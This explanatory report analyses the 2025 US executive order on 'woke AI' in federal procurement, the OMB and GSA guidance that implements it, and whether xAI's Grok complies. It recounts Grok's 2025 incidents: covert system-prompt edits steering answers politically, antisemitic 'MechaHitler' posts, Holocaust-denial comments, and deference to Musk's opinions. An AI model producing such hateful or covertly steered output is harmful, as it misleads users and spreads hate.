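# Grok and the "Preventing Woke AI" executive order on federal procurement

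## What does the order require of the AI models the government buys?

Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which President Donald Trump signed on July 23, 2025, tells US agencies to buy only AI language models that are truthful and politically neutral. The government also buys Grok, a chatbot that posted praise of Adolf Hitler two weeks before the order. A coalition of civil society groups has warned the White House budget office that buying Grok violates the order, according to a Lawfare article by a member of one of the groups. Whether the coalition is right depends on the order's wording, which requires a good deal less than the title suggests.

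Grok is a chatbot from xAI, a company Elon Musk founded, which has sold it as the alternative to "woke" AI. Like ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, Grok runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions in ordinary language. Developers can shape the answers by selecting the training text, by training the model toward answers that paid raters prefer, or by writing a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software adds to whatever the user types. System prompts matter most here, because a developer can change one in minutes and anyone who reads one can see what the developer asked for.

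### The text

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), published in the Federal Register, has most of its heated language in the first section, which states the order's purpose. That section calls "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) a destructive ideology and "an existential threat to reliable AI". It lists as DEI the suppression or distortion of facts about race or sex, the manipulation of how outputs represent race and sex, and discrimination on either ground. It also lists the "incorporation" of concepts like critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. Almost anyone would count distorted facts and discrimination as faults, but a model needs some of these concepts to answer an ordinary question about civil rights law, and the order doesn't explain what incorporating one means.

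The order gives three examples of biased AI without naming the companies. In the best known, a model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings when users asked for pictures. This was Google's Gemini, whose image tool caused an uproar in February 2024, though TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* also mentions Meta's Imagine. Another model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but did so for other races. A third said that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Gizmodo's *Can 'MechaHitler' Pass Trump's Anti-Woke AI Test?* traces the third example to a question people asked Gemini about Caitlyn Jenner. It attributes the refused images to Gemini less clearly.

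Two of these examples concern pictures, but the order covers only LLMs, which it defines as models that generate "natural-language responses to user prompts". It may not cover a model that generates only images.

The operative sections are much drier than the preamble. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, said on a podcast that the two read as if different people had written them (Frazier, Rozenshtein and DiResta, 2025, *Renée DiResta and Alan Rozenshtein on the 'Woke AI' Executive Order*). Their definitions cover "agency" and "LLM" but not "DEI" or "woke". The preamble could still do harm, because an official who has to interpret a vague term will probably look there. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser who designed the order with Sriram Krishnan, told reporters that "really DEI is the main one" among the biases in question (Axios, *Trump signs executive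 order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*).

Section 3 contains the two requirements, which the order calls the Unbiased AI Principles. Agencies may procure only LLMs "developed in accordance with" both.

- **Truth-seeking.** An LLM must be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". It must put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is "incomplete or contradictory".
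- **Ideological neutrality.** LLMs must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments into an LLM's outputs", with an exception for judgments "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

The order gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that tells agencies how to carry out such directives, 120 days to issue guidance. The deadline was November 20, 2025, and OMB published its memo on December 11. The guidance had to allow for technical limits, let vendors comply in different ways, and make exceptions "as appropriate" for national security systems. It also had to list factors for agencies to consider when deciding whether to apply the principles to LLMs they build themselves and to other kinds of AI.

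Agencies had 90 days from the guidance to adopt procedures for checking compliance. Every LLM contract they sign after the guidance must require the model to follow the principles. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke it and didn't fix the problem within a reasonable period, the vendor pays the cost of taking the model out of government use. Agencies must add the same terms to older contracts only "to the extent practicable" and as far as the law and the existing contract terms allow.

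Under a standard clause at the end, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. Outside groups that consider Grok biased can complain if an agency buys it, but they cannot sue based on the order alone.

### How far it reaches

The order applies only to the models the government buys. Rozenshtein gave the example of a company that sells a "WokeGPT" to the public and a different model to agencies. Only the model for agencies has to comply. The order doesn't settle how much the behavior of a public version counts against the version an agency licenses. This matters for Grok because the Hitler posts came from the public chatbot on X. Critics can cite the phrase "developed in accordance with", which draws attention to how the developer built the model as well as to what the model produces for one customer.

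The order's ban on encoded judgments also requires intent, and a model can lean politically without anyone having meant it to. *Trump is targeting 'woke AI.' Here's what that means* (Oremus, 2025) describes research by Fabio Motoki of the University of East Anglia and co-authors, who found that GPT-4 answered political questionnaires much as the average Democrat would. That result alone would not establish a violation, because an agency would also need grounds to think that OpenAI had deliberately built in the lean. AI scholars told NPR that no proof of this exists for any major chatbot (Michigan Public, *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies*, 2025).

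Even the Gemini pictures are hard to judge under the order. According to an Associated Press report in The Star, *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government encourages tech giants* (2025), Google said it had overcompensated for image technology that tends to favor lighter-skinned people. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and Trump adviser, called the result "100% intentional". Google plainly intended some added variety, but the order does not specify exactly what a developer must intend. It is therefore unclear whether Google "intentionally encoded" an ideological judgment or wrote a clumsy correction with results nobody wanted.

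The disclosure provisions soften the order the most. The order required OMB to let vendors meet the neutrality principle's transparency requirement by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents. OMB also had to avoid, where practicable, demanding model weights, the numbers that training produces and that companies guard most closely. Because the system prompt is only one of the documents a vendor can disclose, *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a paper on rules for systems that run on natural-language instructions, classes it as an optional transparency document in US procurement.

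Suppose a vendor supplies a chatbot to the Department of Labor with this line in its system prompt: "When asked about the minimum wage, give the case against raising it first and at greater length." An analyst who asks for a summary of the debate gets a lopsided one. If the vendor has kept the prompt secret, it is in breach, because it has intentionally encoded a partisan judgment that the analyst neither requested nor can see. If the vendor publishes the prompt and links to it from the chat window, it complies, even though the summary is the same, because the judgment is now "readily accessible to the end user". The vendor would also comply without any such instruction if the analyst had asked for a one-sided brief, or if the slant had come unintentionally from the training text.

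The exception applies only to the neutrality principle, so if the line were an instruction to misstate employment figures, publishing it would not cure the breach of truth-seeking. The exception also concerns what the *end user* can see, while the instruction to OMB does not specify who must receive the disclosure. A prompt kept in a contracting officer's files arguably satisfies the OMB instruction but not the exception. The demand for "neutral, nonpartisan tools" has no exception attached, so a strict official could hold a published slant against a vendor, although the order's description of the principle as a requirement "to be transparent about ideological judgments" supports the opposite reading.

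Settling on transparency is defensible. Rumman Chowdhury, who formerly led machine learning ethics at Twitter, told Oremus that political neutrality in a model is "not a thing", because a balanced answer on gun control might strike a Texan as liberal, a New Yorker as conservative and a French user as radical. Rozenshtein agrees that no model can be technically neutral, but thinks government can sensibly want something weaker, a model that is tolerant and open-minded across a wide range of views. Renée DiResta, a Georgetown researcher on the same podcast, concluded that the best remedy available is letting people see the instructions.

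### The free speech objection

Critics immediately attacked the order as an abuse of the government's buying power. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, told Oremus that the order is not itself neutral, because it rules out certain left-leaning viewpoints and no right-leaning ones. In First Amendment terms, he is alleging viewpoint discrimination, the kind of speech restriction that US courts tolerate least. His criticism fits the order's preamble better than its rule, which bans encoding "partisan or ideological" judgments of any kind and would cover the minimum wage instruction above. But DEI is the only dogma the principle names, and a neutrally worded rule can still be enforced against only one side.

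On the day the order was signed, according to his office, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, put the objection in letters to the heads of six companies, including xAI. Markey (2025) calls the effort "patently unconstitutional" and urges the companies to fight it, arguing that contracts worth millions or billions would push them to avoid any output that might upset the administration. As a counterexample, he cites Grok's May 2025 post that "xAI tried to train me to appeal to the right" and complains that congressional Republicans did not react. A chatbot's account of its own training is poor evidence of how it was trained, but Markey's point about selective outrage does not require the post to be true. His argument is weaker where he attacks an "unspecified, vague definition of ideological neutrality", because he does not address the disclosure route.

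The main reply is that a customer may choose what it buys. Rozenshtein relies on *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), in which the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the government could fund family planning while refusing to pay for abortion counseling, even though such counseling is protected speech. On this view, an agency is well within its rights to pick a chatbot for its own staff. Rozenshtein calls the order "likely constitutional" and its principles reasonable, "if imperfectly articulated", in a passage reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (2025). Jain concedes that government has some latitude to set standards for products, as long as the standards relate to its purposes in using them. But the Supreme Court does not let government use its spending to control what contractors say outside the contract, as Jain's organization pointed out to Axios.

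A lot depends on whether compliance changes the models that customers outside the government use. Rozenshtein doubts it will, because steering a model through its training data is difficult, while writing a separate system prompt for government customers is easy and disclosing one is even easier. The Brennan Center's *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) takes the opposite view. It argues that companies might block prompts on sensitive subjects, tell the model to treat presidential orders as authoritative, or train it on text that denies climate change, and a student using ChatGPT would then get much the same answers as an official at the Environmental Protection Agency. Rozenshtein accepts that such spillover would make a First Amendment challenge easier to argue.

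Critics worry that companies will censor themselves whatever the order's text requires. Jim Secreto, a Commerce Department official under President Biden, told the Associated Press that federal contracts create "strong pressure for companies to self-censor", and likened the approach to a softer version of China's. Neil Chilson, a Republican former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, rejected the comparison. He said Chinese regulators make companies filter banned content, whereas this order requires no particular output and "doesn't even prohibit an ideological agenda" if the developer discloses it. Chilson reads the text more accurately, and OpenAI's first response fits his reading, since the company thought ChatGPT was already consistent with the order. But Secreto's concern is how nervous vendors behave when the text is vague and the customer is powerful. The Brennan Center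 raises the same concern when it asks what happens if a chatbot's answer offends the administration and goes viral. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* (2025) adds that large companies can absorb the legal risk of guessing wrong more easily than startups can.

No court appears to have ruled on the order as of early December 2026. Courts have split on the administration's other measures against DEI. Law360's *Groups Can't Freeze Order Mandating Contractor DEI Rule* reports that a federal judge in Maryland declined to block an order that makes contractors disavow "racially discriminatory DEI activities", because its opponents had not shown that it likely violates free speech. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Anti-DEI Efforts Struggle Under Federal Judges' Scrutiny* reports that several other courts have found anti-DEI policies unconstitutionally vague or contrary to the First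 Amendment. None of those policies concerned the output of an AI model.

The closest ruling on an AI vendor is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on August 27, 2026. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had publicly refused to let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The administration responded by ordering every agency to stop using Anthropic's products and labeling the company a supply chain risk. The court accepted that the Defense Department may choose any AI vendor it likes, but held that these measures were unlawful retaliation for speech. It also distinguished between the government acting as a contracting party, when judges weigh its interests as a customer against the contractor's speech, and as a sovereign, when it gets less deference.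 Executive Order 14319 works through contract terms, so the government would probably defend it as an exercise of its contracting power. An agency that used the order to punish a company for its public views would have a much weaker case.

A direct court test of the order may not come soon. The companies best placed to bring one want to sell to the government, and Rozenshtein doubted that any of them would sue it.

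## Did Grok fit the order, as xAI marketed it and as it behaved?

xAI had less reason than its competitors to fight the order, which asks for something close to what Musk had promised for two years. In April 2023, before Grok existed, Musk told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that he would build a "maximum truth-seeking AI", according to Associated Press' *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023). He complained in the same interview that ChatGPT "is being trained to be politically correct".

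The launch text that November, xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023), was milder. In it, xAI promised answers to "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems" and tools useful to people of all "political views", and admitted that the model could still produce false information. The pitch was stronger by the launch of Grok 3 in February 2025. The Star's *Musk launches ‘scary smart’ AI chatbot* (2025) quotes Musk promising "a maximally truth-seeking AI", even where the truth is "at odds with what is politically correct".

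The order titles its first principle "Truth-seeking", and its preamble, like Musk, treats left-wing ideology as the main thing that keeps a model from the truth. The Associated Press report in The Star noted the similarity, but this doesn't show that xAI helped draft the order. Sacks publicly credited the conservative strategist Chris Rufo with helping to define "woke". xAI's spokesperson, Katie Miller, who had previously worked for Trump, responded to the Associated Press's questions about the order by referring to a company comment that called his AI announcements a "positive step". She did not answer when asked how the order would affect Grok.

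Grok's fit with the order was open to question because the order's second principle forbids hidden slant in either direction, and Musk was promoting Grok as a correction to slant on one side. In June 2025 he asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" to use in training Grok. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, found that the replies included claims that Michelle Obama is a man and that secondhand smoke isn't real. It is unclear whether xAI trained Grok on any of them.

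### The "white genocide" replies

Grok's best-known failures of 2025 involved the public bot on X, and none could have breached the order because they came before it was issued on July 23. They still help show what the order would cover if an agency's model behaved the same way. In each case, it matters whether the output was false, whether anyone at xAI intended the slant, and whether a user could have seen the cause.

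At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed Grok's system prompt, and the bot began answering questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks on "white genocide" in South Africa. When a user asked it to confirm a pitcher's salary, it replied that the genocide claim was "highly debated", cited reports of violence against white farmers, and said South African courts had called the narrative "imagined". The replies stopped within a few hours and many were deleted, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

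xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that told Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". Its statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces, promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could review every change. xAI also said it would stop employees from editing the prompt without review. It did not say what had happened to the people responsible, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* pointed out.

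Few sentences in the salary reply are plainly false, but it left a factual question unanswered and presented as an open debate a claim for which, Czopek writes, there is no evidence. Either fault could count against it under truth-seeking. The breach of neutrality would be much clearer, because somebody wrote an instruction about a political subject the user hadn't asked about, and xAI had not yet started publishing its prompts. xAI's best defense would be that the order bans what "developers" intentionally encode and doesn't specify whether an employee acting without permission counts as the developer. That defense would have been weaker by May, because xAI had already used it once. In February, users had found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Trump spread misinformation. The xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who "pushed the change because they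 thought it would help", and xAI reversed it.

Also in mid-May, Grok wrote that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, since "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". This fails truth-seeking on any reading. The duty to admit uncertainty does not excuse the comment, because the reliable evidence on the death toll is neither incomplete nor contradictory. According to a bipartisan letter to Musk, released by the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2025), xAI attributed the comment to an unauthorized modification. But The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI had not clarified whether the May 14 change caused it. Without knowing the cause, nobody can say whether the slant was intended.

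### The Hitler posts

Two changes preceded Grok's antisemitic posts of July 8, 2025, and accounts of the episode often treat them as one. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI added lines to Grok's published prompt, including instructions to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. Users saw a shift to the right before the antisemitic posts drew attention. Fortune (2025) described a reply that called the election of more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

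The second change came at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, when xAI updated code that feeds the bot on X. xAI said the update accidentally restored instructions the company had retired. It ran experiments to find which lines had caused the problem and identified three. The first told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second told it to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. xAI said that together these lines made Grok go along with whatever a thread already contained, including hate speech.

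The update was live for 16 hours. In that time Grok, then running on Grok 3, wrote that people with surnames like Steinberg "keep popping up in extreme leftist activism", named Hitler as the historical figure best suited to deal with "anti-white hate", and called itself "MechaHitler". According to the letter from members of Congress, it repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times within an hour. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI disabled the bot, removed the old code, restructured the system and published a new prompt. Musk attributed the behavior to Grok being "too compliant to user prompts".

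There are two reasons to be wary of this account. First, the "not afraid to offend" line that xAI blamed appeared nowhere in the history of its published prompts. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, noticed this after initially suspecting the published lines about the media and political incorrectness. Less than two months after promising to show the public every prompt change, xAI was running its bot on unpublished text. Second, Willison relays Ian Bicking's argument that a prompt edit alone can't be the whole story, since similar edits don't turn other companies' models into Nazis. Musk partly agreed. On July 12 he wrote that he had spent hours on the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning the underlying model that xAI trains before it adds any prompt. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic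 rants that praised Hitler* reproduces the post.

These posts were far uglier than the May replies, but they are harder to classify as violations of the neutrality principle, because a violation requires intent. xAI plainly wanted a bot that would offend the politically correct, but no evidence has emerged that it wanted one that would praise Hitler. An official could argue that the "not afraid to offend" line was a hidden ideological judgment. xAI would answer that the line concerned Grok's manner, and that the company had already withdrawn it before a bug brought it back. xAI's answer probably fits the order's wording better.

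The truth-seeking principle has no intent requirement, so an agency would do better to rely on it. But it covers only requests for "factual information or analysis", and the user who asked which figure could best "deal with this problem" wanted an opinion. The claims Grok made while answering, such as the supposed pattern of Jewish surnames, are stronger evidence. When a user asked why Hitler would be effective, Grok recommended camps and justified them with the grotesque historical claim that "History shows half-hearted responses fail".

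### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

Musk launched Grok 4 on July 9, the day after the Hitler posts, again as "maximally truth-seeking". Within two days users had noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on the first attempt by asking Grok which side it supported in the Israel–Palestine conflict and adding "One word answer only". Grok searched X for posts by Musk that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Hamas or Gaza. In a similar test by the data scientist Jeremy Howard, 54 of Grok's 64 citations concerned Musk, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). Others saw the same behavior when they asked about abortion, immigration and the First Amendment.

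The system prompt didn't mention Musk, and it instructed Grok to seek sources representing all sides. xAI explained on July 15 that when someone asked Grok "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that xAI had made it, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said. To fix this, xAI added a line to the prompt, which Willison (2025) reprints, requiring answers to come from "independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

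Grok 4's searches for Musk's views were embarrassing for a product sold on its independence, but they would probably pass the neutrality test. The output was an opinion, so it was hardly false. xAI's explanation, if true, rules out intent, and the prompt is consistent with that explanation. Grok also displayed the searches while it worked, as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* describes, so a user who opened the log could see whose opinion was shaping the answer.

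The published prompts matter for the same reason, since disclosure is the easiest way for a vendor to meet the neutrality principle. Their current state is uncertain. xAI's GitHub page, now under the name SpaceXAI, still lists a public collection of prompts for the Grok assistant and the bot on X. But Willison wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major lab publishing the prompts for its chat products. He may have overlooked xAI's collection or thought it too outdated to count. In July 2025 he had complained that xAI updated it by hand, and asked for a system to publish each new prompt automatically.

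### Grok on its own training

Critics can point to a reply from May 2025, quoted by Senator Markey, in which Grok wrote that "xAI tried to train me to appeal to the right", but it shows very little about xAI's intent. Grok was answering a leading question. According to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's Grok AI has a problem*, a user had written that "the smarter you get, the less MAGA likes your answers" and asked why. A language model has no record of its training to consult. It produces a plausible answer from the text it has learned and whatever it can search, and both contained plenty about Musk's dislike of liberal chatbots. In a follow-up quoted by Futurism, Grok wrote that the training was "likely driven by" Musk's criticism of liberal AI bias, wording that suggests a guess based on news coverage.

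Grok's statements about itself can be unreliable. In July, when asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the web, found a viral meme and answered "MechaHitler". Its statements about its instructions deserve more trust, because the system prompt is part of the model's input when it answers. In February, Grok reported that it had been instructed to ignore sources on Musk and Trump, and Babuschkin confirmed this.

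### Measuring the slant

Comparing Grok's answers before and after xAI edited its system prompt gives better evidence of intent. In September 2025, the New York Times put 41 political questions from NORC, a research group at the University of Chicago, to Grok through xAI's API, using xAI's system prompts from different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that under the May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. In June, Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" for replying that right-wing violence tends to be deadlier, a claim that several studies support. Under the July 6 prompt, Grok answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

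By July 11 the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, mainly those about government and the economy. About a third of the answers, mostly on social issues such as abortion, had moved left, according to the Times passage in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Musk was evidently steering Grok's answers, but not very precisely.

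In another case, Musk objected when Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, and promised to "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was low fertility, a frequent concern of Musk's (WVPE, *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself*, 2025). This sequence is stronger evidence of an intentionally encoded judgment than the Hitler posts are. If xAI made the change in a published prompt, it could argue that it had disclosed the judgment. The dispute would then be over whether a file on GitHub is "readily accessible" to someone typing a question on X.

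The Times also tested a business version of Grok that runs without these prompts. Its answers were much more neutral, close to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. An agency that bought that version would avoid most of the slant the Times found.

Grok did better in other tests from 2025. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that in an evaluation Anthropic published in November, Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97% and ahead of GPT-5 at 89% and Meta's Llama 4 at 66%. Anthropic's own two models scored 94% and 95%. eWeek's *Anthropic* outlines the method, which used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 political topics. Each pair made requests from opposing sides, and an AI grader checked whether the two answers were equally helpful. The evaluation measured counterarguments and refusals separately.

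Anthropic competes with xAI, so it had no motive to flatter Grok. Its grader was a Claude model, but *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts with GPT-5 as the grader, and the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. The test's main limitation is that a model can write equally good essays for both sides and still favor one when a user asks it to choose.

Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, from July 2025, measured something closer to that choice by having models rate political statements on a seven-point scale. Grok 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 all scored left of center, with Grok and Claude closest to neutral. Grok was also the most contrarian and the most likely to take extreme positions, so its average may be near neutral partly because strong views in opposite directions cancel out. Brookings' *Is the politicization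 of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had noticeably shifted in response to the politics of Washington.

Two useful tests cover newer versions of Grok, but their results differ sharply on which models are balanced. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) tested six models for The Washington Post on more than two dozen political questions, limiting each answer to 30 words. Schaul marked by hand whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave purely left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which offered Grok by then, did not respond to the Post's request for comment.

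The AI company Vetto instead tested models' neutrality on elections. Simulated users with a range of political views kept pressing the models to agree with them. A panel of four AI models judged the results, and Grok 4.3 came first.

| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments, from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* | Scenarios passed on a single try, from Vetto |
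|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 30% |

Of the four, Gemini is the most balanced when laying out both sides in 30 words and the worst at holding steady when a user pushes it. These are evidently different skills, and the order doesn't specify which one "neutral" means.

The Post's numbers also depend heavily on its setup. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reran the experiment on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and got similar results with the Post's prompt. Without that prompt, and without questions on which one party's voters mostly reject the supposed party line, GPT-5.5's share of purely left-leaning answers fell to 15.8% and Claude's to zero. Grok's 40% is probably inflated too, though the rerun didn't include it. Grok did take a purely right-leaning position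 on trans rights that matches Musk's, and The Decoder reads this as a sign of deliberate intervention. That is possible, but a single answer isn't enough to tell whether Grok was instructed to take that position or picked it up by accident in training.

All of these tests measure balance, but the order puts truth first. The closest thing to a test of truthfulness is a Forum AI study that asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. This suggests that every major vendor, whatever its politics, would struggle to meet a strict reading of the truth-seeking requirement.

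## How did federal guidance turn the order into contract terms?

OMB, the White House budget office, read the order less strictly than it could have. In its guidance of December 11, 2025, it told agencies which documents to collect from vendors but set no test, minimum score or other pass mark. Each agency reads the documents and decides for itself whether the model complies.

OMB's director, Russell Vought, issued the guidance as Memorandum M-26-04. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, repeats the order's two principles almost word for word, but the neutrality principle now forbids favoring "ideological dogmas" without adding "such as DEI". This goes some way toward answering the complaint that the order singles out one side's ideas. It probably changes little in law, since the memo carries out an order that still names DEI.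 (A footnote also misnumbers the order as 14139, which may confuse anyone searching for it.)

### What agencies must ask for

The memo covers any LLM an agency buys, including models built into other software, however the agency plans to use or modify it. It doesn't cover AI that a contractor happens to use for its own paperwork. Agencies don't have to apply the memo to models they get free under an open-source license, though they should check those models against the principles before using them.

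The biggest exemption is for national security systems, a legally defined class of military and intelligence computer systems. OMB only encourages agencies to apply the memo to these systems "to the extent practicable", reasoning that other policies already govern them. The exemption applies to particular systems rather than to the Defense Department as a whole, and the memo expressly covers the military departments. An Army chatbot that drafts personnel memos would probably have to comply, while one that helps analysts sort intelligence probably wouldn't, even though a false or slanted answer could do far more damage in intelligence work.

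For every purchase the memo covers, the agency must ask the vendor for four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the model
- a model, system or data card, in which the developer summarizes the training, the known risks and the benchmark results
- tutorials or other guidance for users
- a way for users to tell the vendor about outputs that violate the principles, for which an email inbox is enough

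An agency may ask for more details if it thinks its planned use requires them, including the system prompt, the kinds of output the vendor's filters block, the results of the vendor's own bias tests, and any changes a reseller has made to the model. It can also ask whether the vendor altered the model to satisfy any government other than the US federal government, which would include US states and the European Union.

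The memo's main weakness is that agencies don't have to request the system prompt. The four mandatory items would probably not show a hidden instruction. The "not afraid to offend" line behind Grok's behavior in July 2025 appeared in no published prompt, and nobody would expect to find it in a tutorial or a usage policy. An agency that requested only the four items would not have seen it.

Even the mandatory items can contain little detail. Merve Hickok, whose organization belongs to the coalition that complained to OMB about Grok, objects in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026) that OMB sets no minimum level of detail for the cards. xAI first released Grok 4 without one. The card it published later acknowledged political bias but gave no meaningful detail about what xAI was doing to reduce it, and the card for Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias".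 Either card would presumably satisfy the memo. Hickok also complains that OMB lets vendors evaluate themselves, whereas its April 2025 memo on buying AI called for independent evaluation. The newer memo supplements the older one, so that requirement may still apply, but OMB didn't repeat it.

Hickok also objects that users' complaints go to the vendor, which has an obvious interest in playing them down. This is a fair criticism of the fourth mandatory item. But OMB also required agencies to update their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026, to include a process for staff to report outputs that violate the principles. OMB doesn't specify who should receive the reports or require anyone to publish them.

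The memo tells agencies to make these requirements "material" to a vendor's eligibility and payment, so that they can end the contract if the vendor refuses to fix a violation. It applies to solicitations and orders that agencies issue after December 11, 2025. Agencies should add the terms to older contracts where practicable, and at the latest before they use an option to extend. Hickok calls this "a massive loophole", because most of the leading developers, including xAI, already had federal contracts. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

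Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* calls the guidance "relatively limited" because it does not stop an agency from buying any particular model. The contracts would determine whether the order had more force than that.

### Three versions of the GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies can buy through, so its standard terms apply to many more purchases than a single department's. In 2026 it wrote three versions of a clause for buying AI, GSAR 552.239-7001, and changed how the clause treated ideology each time.

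| Version | Bans encoding ideological judgments? | Effort the vendor owes | When the government may suspend the model | Limit on the removal costs a vendor owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March draft | Yes, and names DEI | "commercial efforts" | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Any reasonable amount |
| June draft | Yes, and lists methods of doing so | Must "ensure" compliance | Until the vendor fixes the problem | A percentage of contract value, set by the contracting officer |
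| Final text | No | "reasonable efforts" at accuracy | "at any time" | 25% of the affected order |

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), copies most of the order's neutrality principle but omits the exception for judgments that the user has asked for or can readily see. The hypothetical vendor whose system prompt slants a Labor Department chatbot against raising the minimum wage could probably satisfy the order by publishing the prompt, but it would still be in breach under the March draft. GSA may have been shortening the text, but it removed the part of the order that made the neutrality principle easiest to comply with.

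Much of the industry's anger in March was about other parts of the draft, including a ban on all foreign AI components. The draft also gave the government a license to use the AI "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's own policies, which was close to what the Pentagon and Anthropic were fighting about. GSA extended the comment period, and on June 17 it published a revised draft that dropped the license terms and softened the ban on foreign components.

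Ideology was the one area where the revised June draft was stricter, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). GSA removed mention of DEI but now required contractors to "ensure" compliance. The draft also listed ways of introducing a slant, such as selecting training data, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and writing system prompts. Neither that paper nor Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists a restored disclosure exception among the changes.

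Before ending a contract for violations of the principles, the government would have to give the vendor written notice, explain the basis for its finding and let the vendor fix the problem.

### The case against a neutrality clause

More than 75 comments arrived by the August deadline, and many argued that no contractor could promise what GSA was asking. The Association for Competitive Technology, a trade group for small and medium-sized software companies, made this argument most broadly. *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) points out that every developer has to choose its training data intentionally, and concludes that a ban on intentionally embedding judgments through "training data selection" would put virtually all LLMs in violation.

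That reading is too broad. A developer can deliberately choose textbooks over forum posts without intending a political slant. But ACT's point about proof is stronger. Many contractors build on open-weight models, which other companies have trained and anyone can download. These contractors can't audit how the original developer chose its data, so they can't honestly certify that nobody intended a slant.

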